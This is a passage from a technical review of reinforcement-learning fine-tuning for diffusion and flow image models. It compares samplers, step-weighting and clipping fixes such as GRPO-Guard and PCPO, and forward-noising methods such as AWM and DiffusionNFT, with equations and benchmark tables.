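CPS replaces the same share of the noise at every step, however long the step is, so the effect of a given η depends on the number of steps. At t = 0.5, η = 0.7 corresponds to about twice the noise of exact reversal with ten steps and about six times with 30. Wang and Yu chose this design to get varied images. They also describe a version whose noise shrinks as the steps get shorter, and show that Flow-GRPO's rule is a first-order approximation to it.

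Besides changing the sampler, they left out the division by the noise variance when calculating step probabilities, to avoid dividing by nearly zero at the last step. This changes how strongly each step affects the update, so the gain isn't entirely due to cleaner images.

Savani and colleagues add very little noise at the start. The main text of their paper describes the schedule as adding the most noise at t = 1, but the formula gives exactly zero there. Their supplement is consistent with the formula. In it, they argue that early noise should be smaller because it affects the final image most. They also warn against replacing all the noise, because the resulting states would be unlike those the network was trained on. (They overstate Flow-GRPO's excess noise in the supplement by adding the term σ_t²h/2t instead of subtracting it.) The schedule matches the flow model's distribution only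 approximately, but in their experiments it substantially improved both ordinary Flow-GRPO and their own method.

PRECISE does the opposite of this advice on early noise, and each sampler beats Flow-GRPO's in its own paper. Without a direct comparison, it is hard to say how much early noise is best.

PRECISE starts from the observation that the clean-image estimate should change much less during a step than the velocity or the score. Estimating the clean image means ignoring noise, so a little new noise should barely affect the estimate. If the estimate stays fixed during the step, the rest of the equation is linear, and its exact solution is the rule above.

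To check the assumption, Zou and colleagues compared single steps with a reference that split each step into 400 smaller ones. They used eight trajectories from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with ten steps and η = 1.5, and excluded the first and last steps. The clean-image estimate moved about 21% as far as the noisy state, but PRECISE's average error was still only 0.048, compared with 0.485 for Flow-GRPO's rule at the same noise level. Flow-GRPO normally uses about half that much noise, so its usual error is smaller. PRECISE's advantage was largest in the early steps, and by the last step measured its error had risen to 38% of that of Flow-GRPO's rule.

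They also found a flaw in CPS. It builds the next state from its estimate of the clean image, which is an average over possible images. An average varies less than the images themselves, so some variety is lost. PRECISE has the same problem in a single step, but as its steps get shorter, it keeps more of the old noise and the loss vanishes. CPS replaces 79% of the old noise at every step, however short. In a toy problem with data split equally between two rings, CPS put too many samples on the inner ring, even with 1,280 steps.

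Zou and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, CLIP score and HPS together, without guidance or a KL penalty. Runs with 10 steps lasted 3,000 iterations and runs with 30 steps lasted 1,000, so that each took about three days.

| Sampler | PickScore, 10 steps | ImageReward, 10 steps | PickScore, 30 steps | ImageReward, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 22.43 | 1.350 | 22.24 | 1.082 |
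| Flow-GRPO | 23.24 | 1.627 | 23.23 | 1.528 |
| CPS | 23.67 | 1.607 | 23.29 | 1.542 |
| PRECISE | 23.75 | 1.615 | 23.42 | 1.548 |

The PickScore results are consistent with the leftover-noise explanation. CPS beats Flow-GRPO by 0.43 with ten steps, where much more noise is left over, and by only 0.06 with 30. On ImageReward, which was not a training reward, Flow-GRPO is slightly ahead at ten steps, so the cleaner samplers' advantage there may be specific to the rewards they trained on. Flow-GRPO's ten-step images still showed noise after training, so it isn't clear how much of its lower PickScore comes from what the model learned and how much from noise in the evaluation images.

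In the 30-step runs, PRECISE reached the best earlier sampler's final score with 13.1% to 53.2% less training time, which is the paper's headline range. With ten steps, where a better step rule should help most, the saving was 14.2% to 22.1%. On a newer model, FLUX.2 Klein, PRECISE reached a PickScore of 22.79 with 20 steps, compared with 22.59 for Flow-GRPO and 22.49 for CPS. Each configuration had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

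An ablation is meant to separate the effects of the step rule and the noise schedule. Starting from DanceGRPO, switching to the new step rule raised PickScore by 0.83, and then switching to PRECISE's schedule added another 0.49. But the first switch also raised the constant noise level from 0.3 to 0.7, so part of the 0.83 may come from the added noise.

With this step rule, performance was stable from η = 1.0 to 2.0 (half to twice the variance of exact reversal) and got worse at 0.5 and 2.5. Flow-GRPO's usual a = 0.7 falls between 0.5, where performance was worse, and the start of the stable range at 1.0.

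### The reward gap between samplers

Even with cleaner training images, the reward gains may not persist when images are generated without noise. Before fine-tuning, the deterministic and stochastic samplers produce the same distribution in theory, but only because the network's output gives the true score of its own noisy images. Pretraining enforces this at every t. Reward fine-tuning scores only the finished images from one sampler, which, as Sheng and colleagues point out, leaves the intermediate states unregulated. After tuning, the network's output may no longer be the score of any distribution, and changing the sampler's noise level can change the distribution of generated images.

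They call the resulting difference in average reward between the two samplers the reward gap, and prove an upper limit on it. If W is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one would have to move one set of images to turn it into the other, then

W ≤ C · max(η, η²) · √(1 + A)

A limits the average squared size of the network's score, and C depends on the noising process and on how sharply the score can change between nearby states. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, the reward gap is at most L times this bound.

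The bound shows that the gap can't grow faster than the square of the noise level, but it gives little indication of the gap's actual size, because the constants for a real image model are unknown and could be huge. Sheng and colleagues calculate the gap exactly for simple Gaussian examples, where it is close to zero, but in those examples fine-tuning can only shift the average. They also state that the deterministic sampler's reward can't end up below the original model's. This doesn't follow from their argument, because training optimizes the reward of the stochastic sampler.

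Sheng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO for 200 training steps at three noise levels, then generated images with and without noise in the denoising steps. Each row of the table gives the score on the reward used in training.

| Training reward | η | Deterministic sampler | Stochastic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (0.32 before tuning) | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
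| | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| PickScore (20.69 before tuning) | 1.0 | 21.11 | 21.28 |
| | 1.2 | 21.17 | 21.33 |
| | 1.5 | 21.10 | 21.36 |

Most of the improvement carries over to the deterministic sampler. With PickScore, results from stochastic sampling were still improving at η = 1.5, while those from deterministic sampling had started to get worse. Deterministic images generated during training are therefore a better guide to choosing the noise level than the rewards of the training images.

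Much of the gap exists before fine-tuning. At η = 1.2, the untuned model scored 0.160 higher on ImageReward with the stochastic sampler than with the deterministic one. This part of the gap comes from errors in the network or from the finite number of sampling steps. In a longer run trained on PickScore, the ImageReward gap shrank to 0.020 after 1,400 training steps, while the PickScore gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.18 with no clear trend. Soon after step 1,400, the rewards collapsed and the ImageReward gap jumped to 0.564.

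The gap can also favor deterministic sampling. When Sheng and colleagues tuned FLUX with MixGRPO at η = 1.2, images from a fully deterministic sampler scored higher on ImageReward than those from the mixed sampler used in training. In this setup too, training at η = 1.2 gave better results than training at η = 1.0.

These experiments used a DDIM-type step rule designed for high noise levels, so they don't contradict the failure of Flow-GRPO at high a.

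### Varying only the starting noise

The mismatch would disappear if training used the deterministic sampler too. Methods that learn from finished images can do this, because they accept images from any sampler. *Neighbor GRPO* keeps the group comparisons and probability ratios of GRPO, and gets its variety from the starting noise alone:

1. Draw one base noise ε* and make a group of nearby ones, √(1−s²) ε* + sδ_i, where each δ_i is new random noise and s sets how far apart they are.
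2. Denoise them all deterministically, score the images and compute group-relative advantages A_i.
3. Choose one trajectory at random as the anchor. At a given step, recompute its next state y with the current network.
4. Assign each trajectory i in the group, whose recorded state at that time is x_i, the surrogate probability

π_i = exp(−|x_i − y|²) / Σ_k exp(−|x_k − y|²)

5. Use the ratios of these probabilities, before and after the update, in GRPO's clipped objective.

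The formula treats the anchor as if it could leap to any trajectory in the group, with nearer ones more likely. No leap ever happens, in training or in use. On the first update from a batch, the sum in the denominator drops out because the advantages add up to zero, and the gradient with respect to y is

2 Σ_i A_i x_i

The update therefore moves the anchor towards the states of better images and away from those of worse ones. According to the paper, Flow-GRPO moves the centres of its Gaussian steps in much the same way.

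Unlike Flow-GRPO's probabilities, these don't describe how the sampler chose its steps. For an image of 16,384 numbers with s = 0.3, the squared distance between two starting noises is about 2,950. Unless the code rescales the distances, the anchor gets almost all the probability, even though every trajectory appears equally often in the group. The usual proof that a policy gradient points in the right direction on average therefore doesn't apply. Whether moving towards a better neighbour's state at one step leads to a better image depends on how smoothly the images vary between neighbours.

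The method also can't learn which step deserves credit, because all the differences between images come from the starting noise and every step gets the whole image's advantage. Unlike TempFlow-GRPO, it can't try a change at a late step while leaving the early steps alone. Training therefore has less information for dividing credit among the steps, though the paper calls its credit assignment more direct.

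The distance between neighbours, set by s, replaces the noise level as the setting to tune. When trained on HPS alone, FLUX reached 0.357 with s = 0.1, 0.375 with 0.3, 0.379 with 0.5 and 0.364 with independent starting noises. The paper recommends 0.3 because it gave better scores on some other measures. If s is too small, the neighbours differ too little to compare usefully, as happens when Flow-GRPO's a is too small. If the neighbours are too far apart, another trajectory's state is a poor target for the anchor.

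The main benefit is speed. Only the anchor's state depends on the current weights, so one training pass compares it with the entire group, and four anchors are enough for a group of 12. A deterministic trajectory also works with fast higher-order solvers. In the table, all methods were used to train FLUX, and all but DanceGRPO combined HPS, PickScore and ImageReward. MixGRPO-Flash is the fast version of MixGRPO.

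| Method | Sampling steps | Seconds per iteration | HPS | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 25 | 238 | 0.371 | 1.306 |
| MixGRPO | 25 | 238 | 0.366 | 1.604 |
| MixGRPO-Flash | 8 | 129 | 0.343 | 1.409 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 25 | 142 | 0.359 | 1.571 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 8 | 45 | 0.366 | 1.640 |

With eight steps, the method matches MixGRPO's HPS score and takes a fifth of the time per iteration. In the separate comparison on HPS alone, its peak reward tied with BranchGRPO's at 0.379. In a test, 46 people preferred its images to those of the two baselines 72% and 61% of the time.

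Savani and colleagues also tried training without fresh noise, using a different method. They trained the model to make each clean-image estimate match the one from two steps later, and gave more weight to steps that improved the reward. Training was far less stable than with a stochastic sampler.

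## Why equal advantages produce unequal updates across steps

Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step of an image the same advantage, but the late steps change the network far more than the early ones. The advantage multiplies the gradient of a step's log-probability. This gradient is larger when the step adds less noise, and the late steps add the least. A related effect keeps PPO's clipping from working as intended when training reuses a batch of images for several updates.

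### How the noise level weights each step

The KL penalty makes the imbalance easy to calculate. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the closed-form penalty that Liu and colleagues use for a velocity change of length 1 is

C = (h/2)(a/2 + 1/a)² (1−t)/t

With a = 0.7 and steps of length h = 0.1, this gives the 81-fold difference between t = 0.9 and t = 0.1 noted earlier. The velocity change moves the centre of the step's Gaussian the same distance at both times. But the Gaussian is nine times narrower at t = 0.1, and the penalty depends on the square of that distance measured in widths.

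For a given advantage, the pull of the reward part of the update on the velocity is proportional to the distance, √(2C), not to its square.

| | t = 0.9 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the step's noise | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| KL cost C | 0.018 | 0.16 | 1.42 |
| Weight on the reward gradient, √(2C) | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.69 |

In practice the gap is wider, because image models usually take short steps near pure noise and long ones near the finished image. With ten steps, Stable Diffusion 3.5 typically takes a step of about 0.04 at t = 0.96 and about 0.25 at t = 0.25. The formula then gives the later step about 21 times the weight. This agrees well with *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which measured that Flow-GRPO's gradients varied by a factor of roughly 20 across steps.

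The weighting leaves the average update unbiased. A draw from a Gaussian nine times narrower moves the image a ninth as far, so its effect on the reward is about a ninth as large, and dividing by the width makes up for this. However, the variation in reward from other steps doesn't shrink, and the division magnifies it ninefold. Much of the size of late updates therefore comes from unrelated noise. Scaling down late updates can make training steadier, but the update then no longer follows the exact gradient of the expected reward.

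### Why probability ratios drift below 1

On the first update from a batch, every probability ratio is exactly 1. Later updates move the centre of each step's Gaussian from μ_old to μ_new, while the recorded step stays at μ_old + sε, where s is the Gaussian's width. Writing Δ for μ_new − μ_old, the log of the ratio r is

log r = Δ·ε/s − |Δ|²/2s²

The second term is −D, where D is the KL divergence between the two Gaussians. The first term has mean zero and variance |Δ|²/s² = 2D. So log r has mean −D and variance 2D.

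The ratio itself still averages 1, because the mean of a log-normal variable is the exponential of the mean of its log plus half the variance of its log, which here is e^(−D + D) = 1. But its median is e^(−D). For D = 1.42, the median is 0.24 and 80% of ratios are below 1, while a few very large ones keep the average at 1. For D = 0.018, the median is 0.98 and ratios fall above and below 1 almost equally often. The same change in velocity therefore causes much more drift at late steps.

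The log-ratio has a negative mean for any two different distributions, because the KL divergence between them is positive. This includes distributions over words, although Wang, Liang and colleagues attribute the drift to using Gaussian probabilities instead of the word probabilities of language models. Image models differ from language models mainly in how many numbers each step contains and in how the code combines those numbers' probabilities.

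The probability of a step is the product of the probabilities of its d numbers, so the log-probabilities should be added up. According to Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Controlled GRPO*, practical Flow-GRPO code averages them instead. Its "ratio" is then the d-th root of the true one. The log of this root has mean −D/d and variance 2D/d², so the root averages

exp(−D/d + D/d²)

which is below 1. This explains why Wang, Liang and colleagues found ratios that average less than 1, which true probability ratios can't do.

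Averaging also hides how far the model has moved. In a test on a tiny version of Stable Diffusion 3, Wang, Priye and colleagues measured an average log-ratio of −0.0027 at the last step, exactly as their formula predicted. Each image in this test has about 16,000 numbers, so D is about 44 and the median of the true ratio would be around 10⁻¹⁹. Training could not use such ratios directly. The averaged ratios all stay close to 1, but nearly all are below it because the mean log-ratio is about three standard deviations below zero.

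Averaging also helps explain why clipping bands in this field are so narrow. Stable Diffusion 3.5 represents a 512 × 512-pixel image with 65,536 numbers, so a band of 1 ± 0.0001 on the averaged ratio lets the true ratio range from about 0.0014 to 700.

### How the drift disables half of the clipping

PPO's clipping removes a step from the update once the model has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. This happens when the ratio rises above the clipping range for a positive advantage, or falls below it for a negative one. If nearly all ratios drift downwards, training stops pushing the model away from bad samples but keeps pulling it towards good ones.

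Wang, Liang and colleagues recorded how often each limit took effect in Flow-GRPO. No ratio exceeded the upper limit. Many fell below the lower limit, but only at the last trained step. They argue that this imbalance makes images worse while the training reward keeps rising.

GRPO-Guard, their remedy, first replaces the log-ratio with

s(log r + D) = Δ·ε

Adding D removes the drift, and multiplying by s removes the step's noise width from the spread. The reward gradient for each step is then proportional to the step's length h. Dividing each step's loss by h evens this out, so with Flow-GRPO's schedule all steps have the same weight on the velocity. The measured spread in gradient size fell from a factor of about 20 to about 2.5, and both clipping limits took effect about equally often. (For DanceGRPO's constant noise, the published formula multiplies by a correction factor where it should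 divide, which leaves up to a twofold difference between steps.)

The tests compared GRPO-Guard with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and with DanceGRPO on FLUX, for the same number of training steps. Quality in the table is the average of three learned scores (HPS, ImageReward and the newer UnifiedReward), scaled so that the untuned model gets 1.

| Model and training reward | Reward, baseline | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Quality, baseline | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
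|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion, text accuracy | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, text accuracy | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard reached about the same training reward with less damage in every case, though the quality score still fell by 11% in the GenEval run on Stable Diffusion. In the PickScore runs, models trained with Flow-GRPO drew nearly identical faces from different starting noise and distorted people's bodies, which was visible in the images but not reflected in the quality score. Both problems were much milder with GRPO-Guard.

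The comparison used no KL penalty on either side, so it doesn't show whether GRPO-Guard protects quality better than the penalty does. GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate than the baseline (a third as high on Stable Diffusion), which could by itself slow the model's drift from the original.

An ablation on text rendering gives better evidence that clipping matters. Removing only the drift slowed the loss of quality considerably, and equalizing the spread helped further, though the reward then rose a little more slowly. The ablation also tested TempFlow-GRPO's noise weights, which on the first update from a batch scale the gradients in the same way as GRPO-Guard's normalized ratio does before the division by h. Quality collapsed much earlier with these weights than with the normalized ratio. Since both versions start with the same balance between steps, the difference probably comes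 from clipping, if the other settings matched.

### Equal weights or proportional ones

For flow models, Proportionate Credit Policy Optimization (*PCPO*; Lee and Ye, 2025) makes a step's weight on the velocity proportional to the step's length. A step that covers a quarter of the path should count five times as much as one that covers a twentieth. The original weights come from dividing by the noise width, which keeps the average policy gradient correct, so Lee and Ye understate the weights' role when they consider them an accident of the sampler's mathematics.

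PCPO corrects the two main samplers in opposite directions. Flow-GRPO gives the early steps less than their proportional share of the weight, so PCPO raises their relative weight. DanceGRPO uses constant noise, which makes a step's weight roughly proportional to the square root of its length. The short early steps therefore get more than their share, and PCPO lowers their relative weight.

PCPO also replaces the ratio in the training objective with its logarithm. When the ratio is close to 1, its logarithm nearly equals the ratio minus 1, but using the logarithm avoids a rounding error. Lee and Ye found that on the first update, where the ratio should be exactly 1, it averaged 0.99997 to 0.99998. With a clipping band of 1 ± 0.0001, this error alone moves the ratio 20 to 30% of the way to the lower limit. PCPO doesn't remove the drift, but clipping was less frequent in all their main comparisons.

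On FLUX, PCPO reached an HPS score of 0.36 in 148 training epochs, while DanceGRPO took 209. In three tests on older Stable Diffusion models, two of them with DDPO, PCPO needed 20% to 24% fewer epochs than the baseline. In another DDPO test with smaller batches, PCPO reached the higher reward targets sooner but the lower ones later, taking 112 epochs instead of 90 for the lowest. In an ablation with DDPO, the new weights contributed more to the speedup than the logarithm did.

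On FLUX, PCPO's images also stayed closer to the original model's, with an FID of 40.4 compared with 46.2 for DanceGRPO, even though the PCPO model had a higher reward. People preferred PCPO's images after 120 epochs to DanceGRPO's after either 180 or 240. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO's KL penalty, PCPO reached higher rewards while staying closer to the original model.

TempFlow-GRPO emphasizes noisy steps by multiplying the loss by the noise width. This makes a step's weight proportional to its length, exactly with Flow-GRPO's schedule and nearly with DanceGRPO's. Lee and Ye also weight steps in proportion to their length and present this as an advance on TempFlow-GRPO, but the two methods differ more in their reasoning than in their weights.

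They conflict with GRPO-Guard, which divides by the length to stop long steps from dominating. When Lee and Ye tested uniform weights on DanceGRPO, the reward rose slightly faster at first but ended up below that of ordinary DanceGRPO. Wang, Liang and colleagues got good results with nearly uniform weights on the same sampler, but they also fixed the clipping and focused mainly on image quality at a similar reward. Proportional weights may raise the reward faster while uniform weights better preserve quality, but none of these experiments separates the effect of the weights from that of the other changes.

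*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a looser rule, requiring the weights to stay bounded at every time t. GRPO-Guard's weights meet this rule, but Flow-GRPO's do not, because √(2C) grows without limit as t approaches 0.

### Predicting the drift and setting a budget for it

GRPO-Guard and PCPO fix their weights in advance. λ-Controlled GRPO, from September 2026, also adjusts them according to how far the model has moved at each step. Wang, Priye and colleagues define a step's path variance, λ, as the squared shift of its centre measured in noise widths. This is 2D, so the true log-ratio has mean −λ/2 and variance λ. The sampler already computes both centres, so estimating λ takes almost no extra computation. (An appendix gives a shortcut based on velocities that has 1 − a²/2 where Flow-GRPO's equation requires 1 + a²/2. With a = 0.7,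 the shortcut would underestimate λ by 63%, but the main method doesn't use it.)

The method changes the update in two ways:

1. It subtracts the predicted mean from each averaged log-ratio and divides by the predicted standard deviation. It then rescales the result to match the clipping band and shifts it so that the ratios average about 1.
2. It calculates each step's average λ/d across the batch. If this exceeds a budget τ, it multiplies the step's loss by √(τ/(λ/d)). Steps within the budget keep their full weight.

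The first change makes clipping symmetric, but it also stops clipping from limiting how far the model moves. After rescaling, about 31% of ratios fall outside the band however far the model has moved, so only the budget limits its movement. The rescaling also divides by a quantity that is zero on the first update from a batch, so it needs a small added constant to keep the result finite.

The budget τ comes from a target for the effective share of samples, which is the number of equally weighted images that would be as informative as the unequally weighted ones, divided by the total number of images. A target of 95% over five late steps gives τ = −ln(0.95)/5, or about 0.0103. But this formula applies to the full path variance λ, whereas the method compares τ with λ/d, which is thousands of times smaller. The 95% therefore doesn't describe the actual share, and τ works more like an ordinary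 tuning parameter.

Wang, Priye and colleagues compared λ-Controlled GRPO with GRPO-Guard's ratio normalization on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using one GPU and at most 80 training steps. They chose the best checkpoint of each run on a separate set of prompts. Text accuracy was 0.583 with λ-Controlled GRPO and 0.563 with ratio normalization, and 14.4% and 13.0% of images, respectively, had exactly the right text.

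These results are weak evidence for the budget. In the text run, the average λ/d at late steps was 0.0003, about a thirtieth of the budget, so the second change can have had almost no effect. Both accuracies are also no higher than the 0.58 to 0.59 that other papers report for the untuned model, although the test conditions may differ. These runs were also short, and the ratio problems these methods address are most serious in long runs.

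The PickScore experiment is a better test of the budget. With ratio normalization, λ/d at late steps rose to 3.4 times the budget by step 80, while the rescaled PickScore fell from 0.833 at step 40 to 0.813. λ-Controlled GRPO kept λ/d near the budget and continued to improve. On test prompts, its best checkpoint scored 0.836, and the best checkpoint with ratio normalization scored 0.828. The difference is statistically clear across the 762 prompts, but the statistical test doesn't account for variation between training runs.

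On FLUX, λ-Controlled GRPO and Flow-GRPO both scored 0.843 on PickScore. λ-Controlled GRPO's lead on text accuracy, 0.661 to 0.643, was within the margin of error, and the GenEval scores were also too close to tell apart. Clipping affected 96% to 99% of Flow-GRPO's ratios and 6% to 10% of λ-Controlled GRPO's. These percentages describe different kinds of ratio, as Wang, Priye and colleagues acknowledge, and the rescaling largely determines the second range. Flow-GRPO's task performance is more informative, because it did about as well on two of the three tasks with almost all of its ratios outside the clipping band.

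### Balanced updates still share one score

None of the three methods changes the advantage, which is the same for every step of an image. In the earlier example of the giraffes and the smudged sign, the methods change how strongly the update discourages the helpful noise draw and the harmful one, but the update still discourages both. The methods' weights depend on the sampler's schedule and on how far the model has moved, so the weights would be the same if the helpful draw had ruined the giraffes instead.

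## From September 2025: learning from finished images instead of recorded steps

GRPO-Guard, PCPO and λ-Controlled GRPO rebalance the updates that come from recorded denoising steps. Another group of methods throws the recorded steps away. These forward-noising methods keep only the finished image and its score, and make new noisy states from it in the same way as pretraining does:

1. Generate a group of images for one prompt, with any sampler.
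2. Score them and compute group-relative advantages.
3. For each image x_0, draw a random time t and fresh noise ε, and form x_t = (1−t)x_0 + tε.
4. Train the network on x_t with the usual flow-matching target, ε − x_0. Pull the velocity towards the target if the image scored well, and push it away if the image scored badly.

These methods don't need the probability of a denoising step, so they can use a fast deterministic sampler, and the number of noise levels they train on per image doesn't depend on how many steps the sampler took. Reward-weighted regression, which performed worse than DDPO in 2023, also trained on re-noised images, but it gave bad images a small weight, whereas most of the newer methods give them a negative one.

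### A recorded step as a noisy target

Xue, Ge and colleagues reached this approach by asking what DDPO's step probabilities train the network to predict. A step's centre depends linearly on the velocity, so moving the centre towards the recorded next state is a regression of the velocity, as in pretraining. However, DDPO's regression target points to the next state x_s instead of the finished image, and x_s is only slightly less noisy than x_t and contains fresh noise.

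Their theorem compares the two targets in terms of scores. The clean target is ∇log p(x_t | x_0) and the noisy one is ∇log p(x_t | x_s), with 0 ≤ s < t and gradients with respect to x_t. For a given x_t, both have the same average, which is the true score. But their covariances differ:

Cov(noisy target | x_t) = Cov(clean target | x_t) + κ(s,t) I

κ(s,t) = (1−t)²s² / (t² [t²(1−s)² − s²(1−t)²])

The extra variance κ is zero at s = 0 and grows as s approaches t. It applies to each of the image's d numbers, so the total increase is dκ.

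Suppose an "image" is a single standard normal number and t = 0.5. The clean target then has a variance of 2. A recorded step of length 0.1 ends at s = 0.4, which makes κ = 3.2 and the noisy target's variance 5.2. With a step of 0.02 the variance is 25, because the fresh noise is large compared with the distance the step covers. (At t = 0.5 these figures are the same for the velocity as for the score.)

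The gap should be relatively larger for real images. Neighbouring parts of a noisy image help reveal the clean image, which reduces the clean target's variance, while κ is the same for any data.

The two averages agree because, once x_0 and x_t are known, x_s varies only because of noise, and averaging over that noise gives the clean target. The advantage depends only on the finished image, so the averages still agree when both targets are multiplied by it. Replacing the noisy target with the clean one therefore removes variance without changing the average update, apart from a weight that depends on t.

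Xue, Ge and colleagues tested the effect without rewards by pretraining models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64, two datasets of small images. The noisy target gave worse FID throughout training, with all other settings identical.

The theorem assumes a perfect network and a sampler that exactly reverses the noising process. Flow-GRPO uses only a quarter of that sampler's noise variance. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the variance of a recorded step's target at any noise level. At t = 0.5 with steps of 0.1, the variance is 5.0 for exact reversal and 3.2 for Flow-GRPO's usual setting. Flow-GRPO's target is therefore less noisy than the theorem suggests, but still noisier than the clean target in this example.

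### Advantage Weighted Matching

Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), the method that follows from this argument, treats the whole image as one choice. In place of the image's intractable log-probability, AWM uses the flow-matching loss, which gives a bound on it when the squared error at time t has weight (1−t)/t. For one image the update is

−A ∇ [w(t) |v_θ(x_t) − (ε − x_0)|²]

averaged over six random times. Each batch serves for a single update, so the probability ratio is always 1. A penalty on the squared difference in velocity keeps the network close to a reference model, which in the main experiments is a moving average of the network itself rather than the original model.

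With the weight (1−t)/t, an error at t = 0.1 counts 81 times as much as one at t = 0.9. Xue, Ge and colleagues found that w(t) = 1 or w(t) = t worked better. They used w(t) = t, which favours the noisy end, so an error at t = 0.9 counts nine times as much as one at t = 0.1. With that weight, the loss is no longer the bound that justified it. The change doesn't affect the variance argument, because that argument compares targets at a single value of t.

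### What DiffusionNFT does with good and bad images

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, do without probabilities altogether. They convert each raw reward R into a number r between 0 and 1:

r = ½ + ½ clip((R − group mean)/Z, −1, 1)

Z sets the scale and can be the standard deviation of all the rewards. An average image gets r = ½. Let v_old be the velocity of the model that generated the images and v_θ that of the network in training. The method forms two mixtures of them:

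v⁺ = (1−β)v_old + βv_θ

v⁻ = (1+β)v_old − βv_θ

With β = 1, v⁺ is simply v_θ, and v⁻ is its mirror image on the other side of v_old. Writing v for the target ε − x_0, the loss is

r |v⁺ − v|² + (1−r) |v⁻ − v|²

For a high-reward image the first term dominates and pulls v_θ towards the target. For a low-reward image the second term dominates. It pulls the mirror image towards the target, which moves v_θ the opposite way. Expanding the squares shows where a single image would send the network if it were the only one:

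v_θ = v_old + (2r − 1)(v − v_old)/β

Suppose v_old = 0.5 and the target is 0.9. With β = 1, an image with r = 0.9 pushes the velocity toward 0.82, one with r = 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and one with r = 0.1 pushes it toward 0.18. Zheng and colleagues use β = 1, or β = 0.1 to make the reward rise faster. With β = 0.1, the images with r = 0.9 and r = 0.1 push the velocity toward 3.7 and −2.7, both far from the target.

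Even so, the push away from a bad image eventually stops. In AWM, a negative advantage multiplies a squared error, so moving further from the target always lowers that part of the loss. Only the penalty limits how far the network moves.

Many images can lead to the same x_t, but the network outputs only one velocity for all of them. The loss is minimized by v_old + (2/β)Δ, where Δ is the average of r(v − v_old) over those images. This has the same form as classifier-free guidance, with good and bad images in place of the prompted and unprompted predictions. Training on re-noised images keeps the network only approximately a valid flow model, although Zheng and colleagues say it remains valid. For large updates, v_old + (2/β)Δ is generally not the velocity field of any distribution of images, and the same is true of a guided velocity.

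Their ablations show how delicate the method is:

- Without the v⁻ term, rewards collapsed almost immediately. In language models, training on good outputs alone is a strong baseline.
- When v_old was a fresh copy of the network after every iteration, learning was fast at first and then collapsed. A slowly trailing average was stable but took too long, so they start with a fast-moving average and slow it down.
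- Weighting the loss by 1−t led to collapse, while giving more weight to noisy states made training more stable. Their default divides the squared error of the clean-image estimate by its average absolute error. In terms of velocity, this is a weight of t divided by the typical size of the error.
- Deterministic samplers gave better results than stochastic ones, particularly on PickScore.

The last result fits Wang and Yu's finding that preference models score images with leftover noise inaccurately. Leftover noise also matters more here because the finished image is itself the training target. AWM did about equally well with either kind of sampler, perhaps because its stochastic solver was more accurate.

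*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to networks that predict the average velocity over a whole stretch of the path.

### Good and bad groups

*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces DGPO, which extends DPO from pairs of images to groups. DPO infers an image's reward from how much more likely the image is under the trained model than under the original. The formula includes an unknown constant for each prompt, which cancels when the loss compares two images. DGPO splits each group into images with above-average rewards and the rest, and weights each image by the size of its advantage. Advantages add up to zero, so the two sets have equal total weight and the constant still cancels.

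If L_i is the squared error of the clean-image estimate for the re-noised image i, L_i^ref is the original model's error on the same state, and b collects the constants, the loss is

−log sigmoid(−b S), with S = Σ_i A_i (L_i − L_i^ref)

and its gradient is

b · sigmoid(b S) · Σ_i A_i ∇L_i

The sum on the right is essentially AWM's update. DGPO adds the factor in front, which starts at ½ and shrinks towards zero as the network fits the good images better than the original model does, and the bad ones worse. Each group therefore stops contributing to the update once the network has learned its ranking. DGPO also uses the same t and the same noise ε for all the images in a group, so that differences between their errors come from the images rather than the noise.

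Like Flow-GRPO, DGPO trains on rough images generated in ten steps. Training on them at all times t visibly degraded the model's output, although text accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.95. DGPO therefore skips the least noisy times, where the network would otherwise learn to reproduce the images' blur.

### Starting from the ideal distribution

*Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) starts from p*, the ideal distribution that Adjoint Matching aims for. Under p*, the noisy versions of a given finished image have the same distribution as in pretraining, so the method can add noise to finished images instead of simulating noisy trajectories, and any sampler can generate those images. The argument strictly holds only at the start and end of training, but the method also worked in between.

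Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM) also replaces Adjoint Matching's reward gradient with the identity behind the policy gradient, which needs only the score. The network learns to match

v_ref + r [(ε − x_0) − v_θ]

where v_ref is the original model's velocity and r is now a signed reward, with the group's mean subtracted. The training code treats the whole expression as a fixed number when it computes gradients. Each image supplies eight re-noised states. *Adjoint Sampling* (2025) had made a similar simplification for a different problem, where the gradient is available.

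RAM approximates Adjoint Matching. It drops the second term of the full derivation, which accounts for the penalty for departing from the original model later in the trajectory. Bergmeister and colleagues tried several ways to keep this term on a two-dimensional problem, but all of them were noisier than RAM, and some required a backward pass along a stored trajectory. Without the term, RAM agrees with the ideal solution for weak rewards but can deviate from it when the reward has a large weight.

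The 2026 velocity-matching paper shows how similar these methods are. Choi, Guo and colleagues write a loss with two parts, which they call reward-based velocity matching (RVM):

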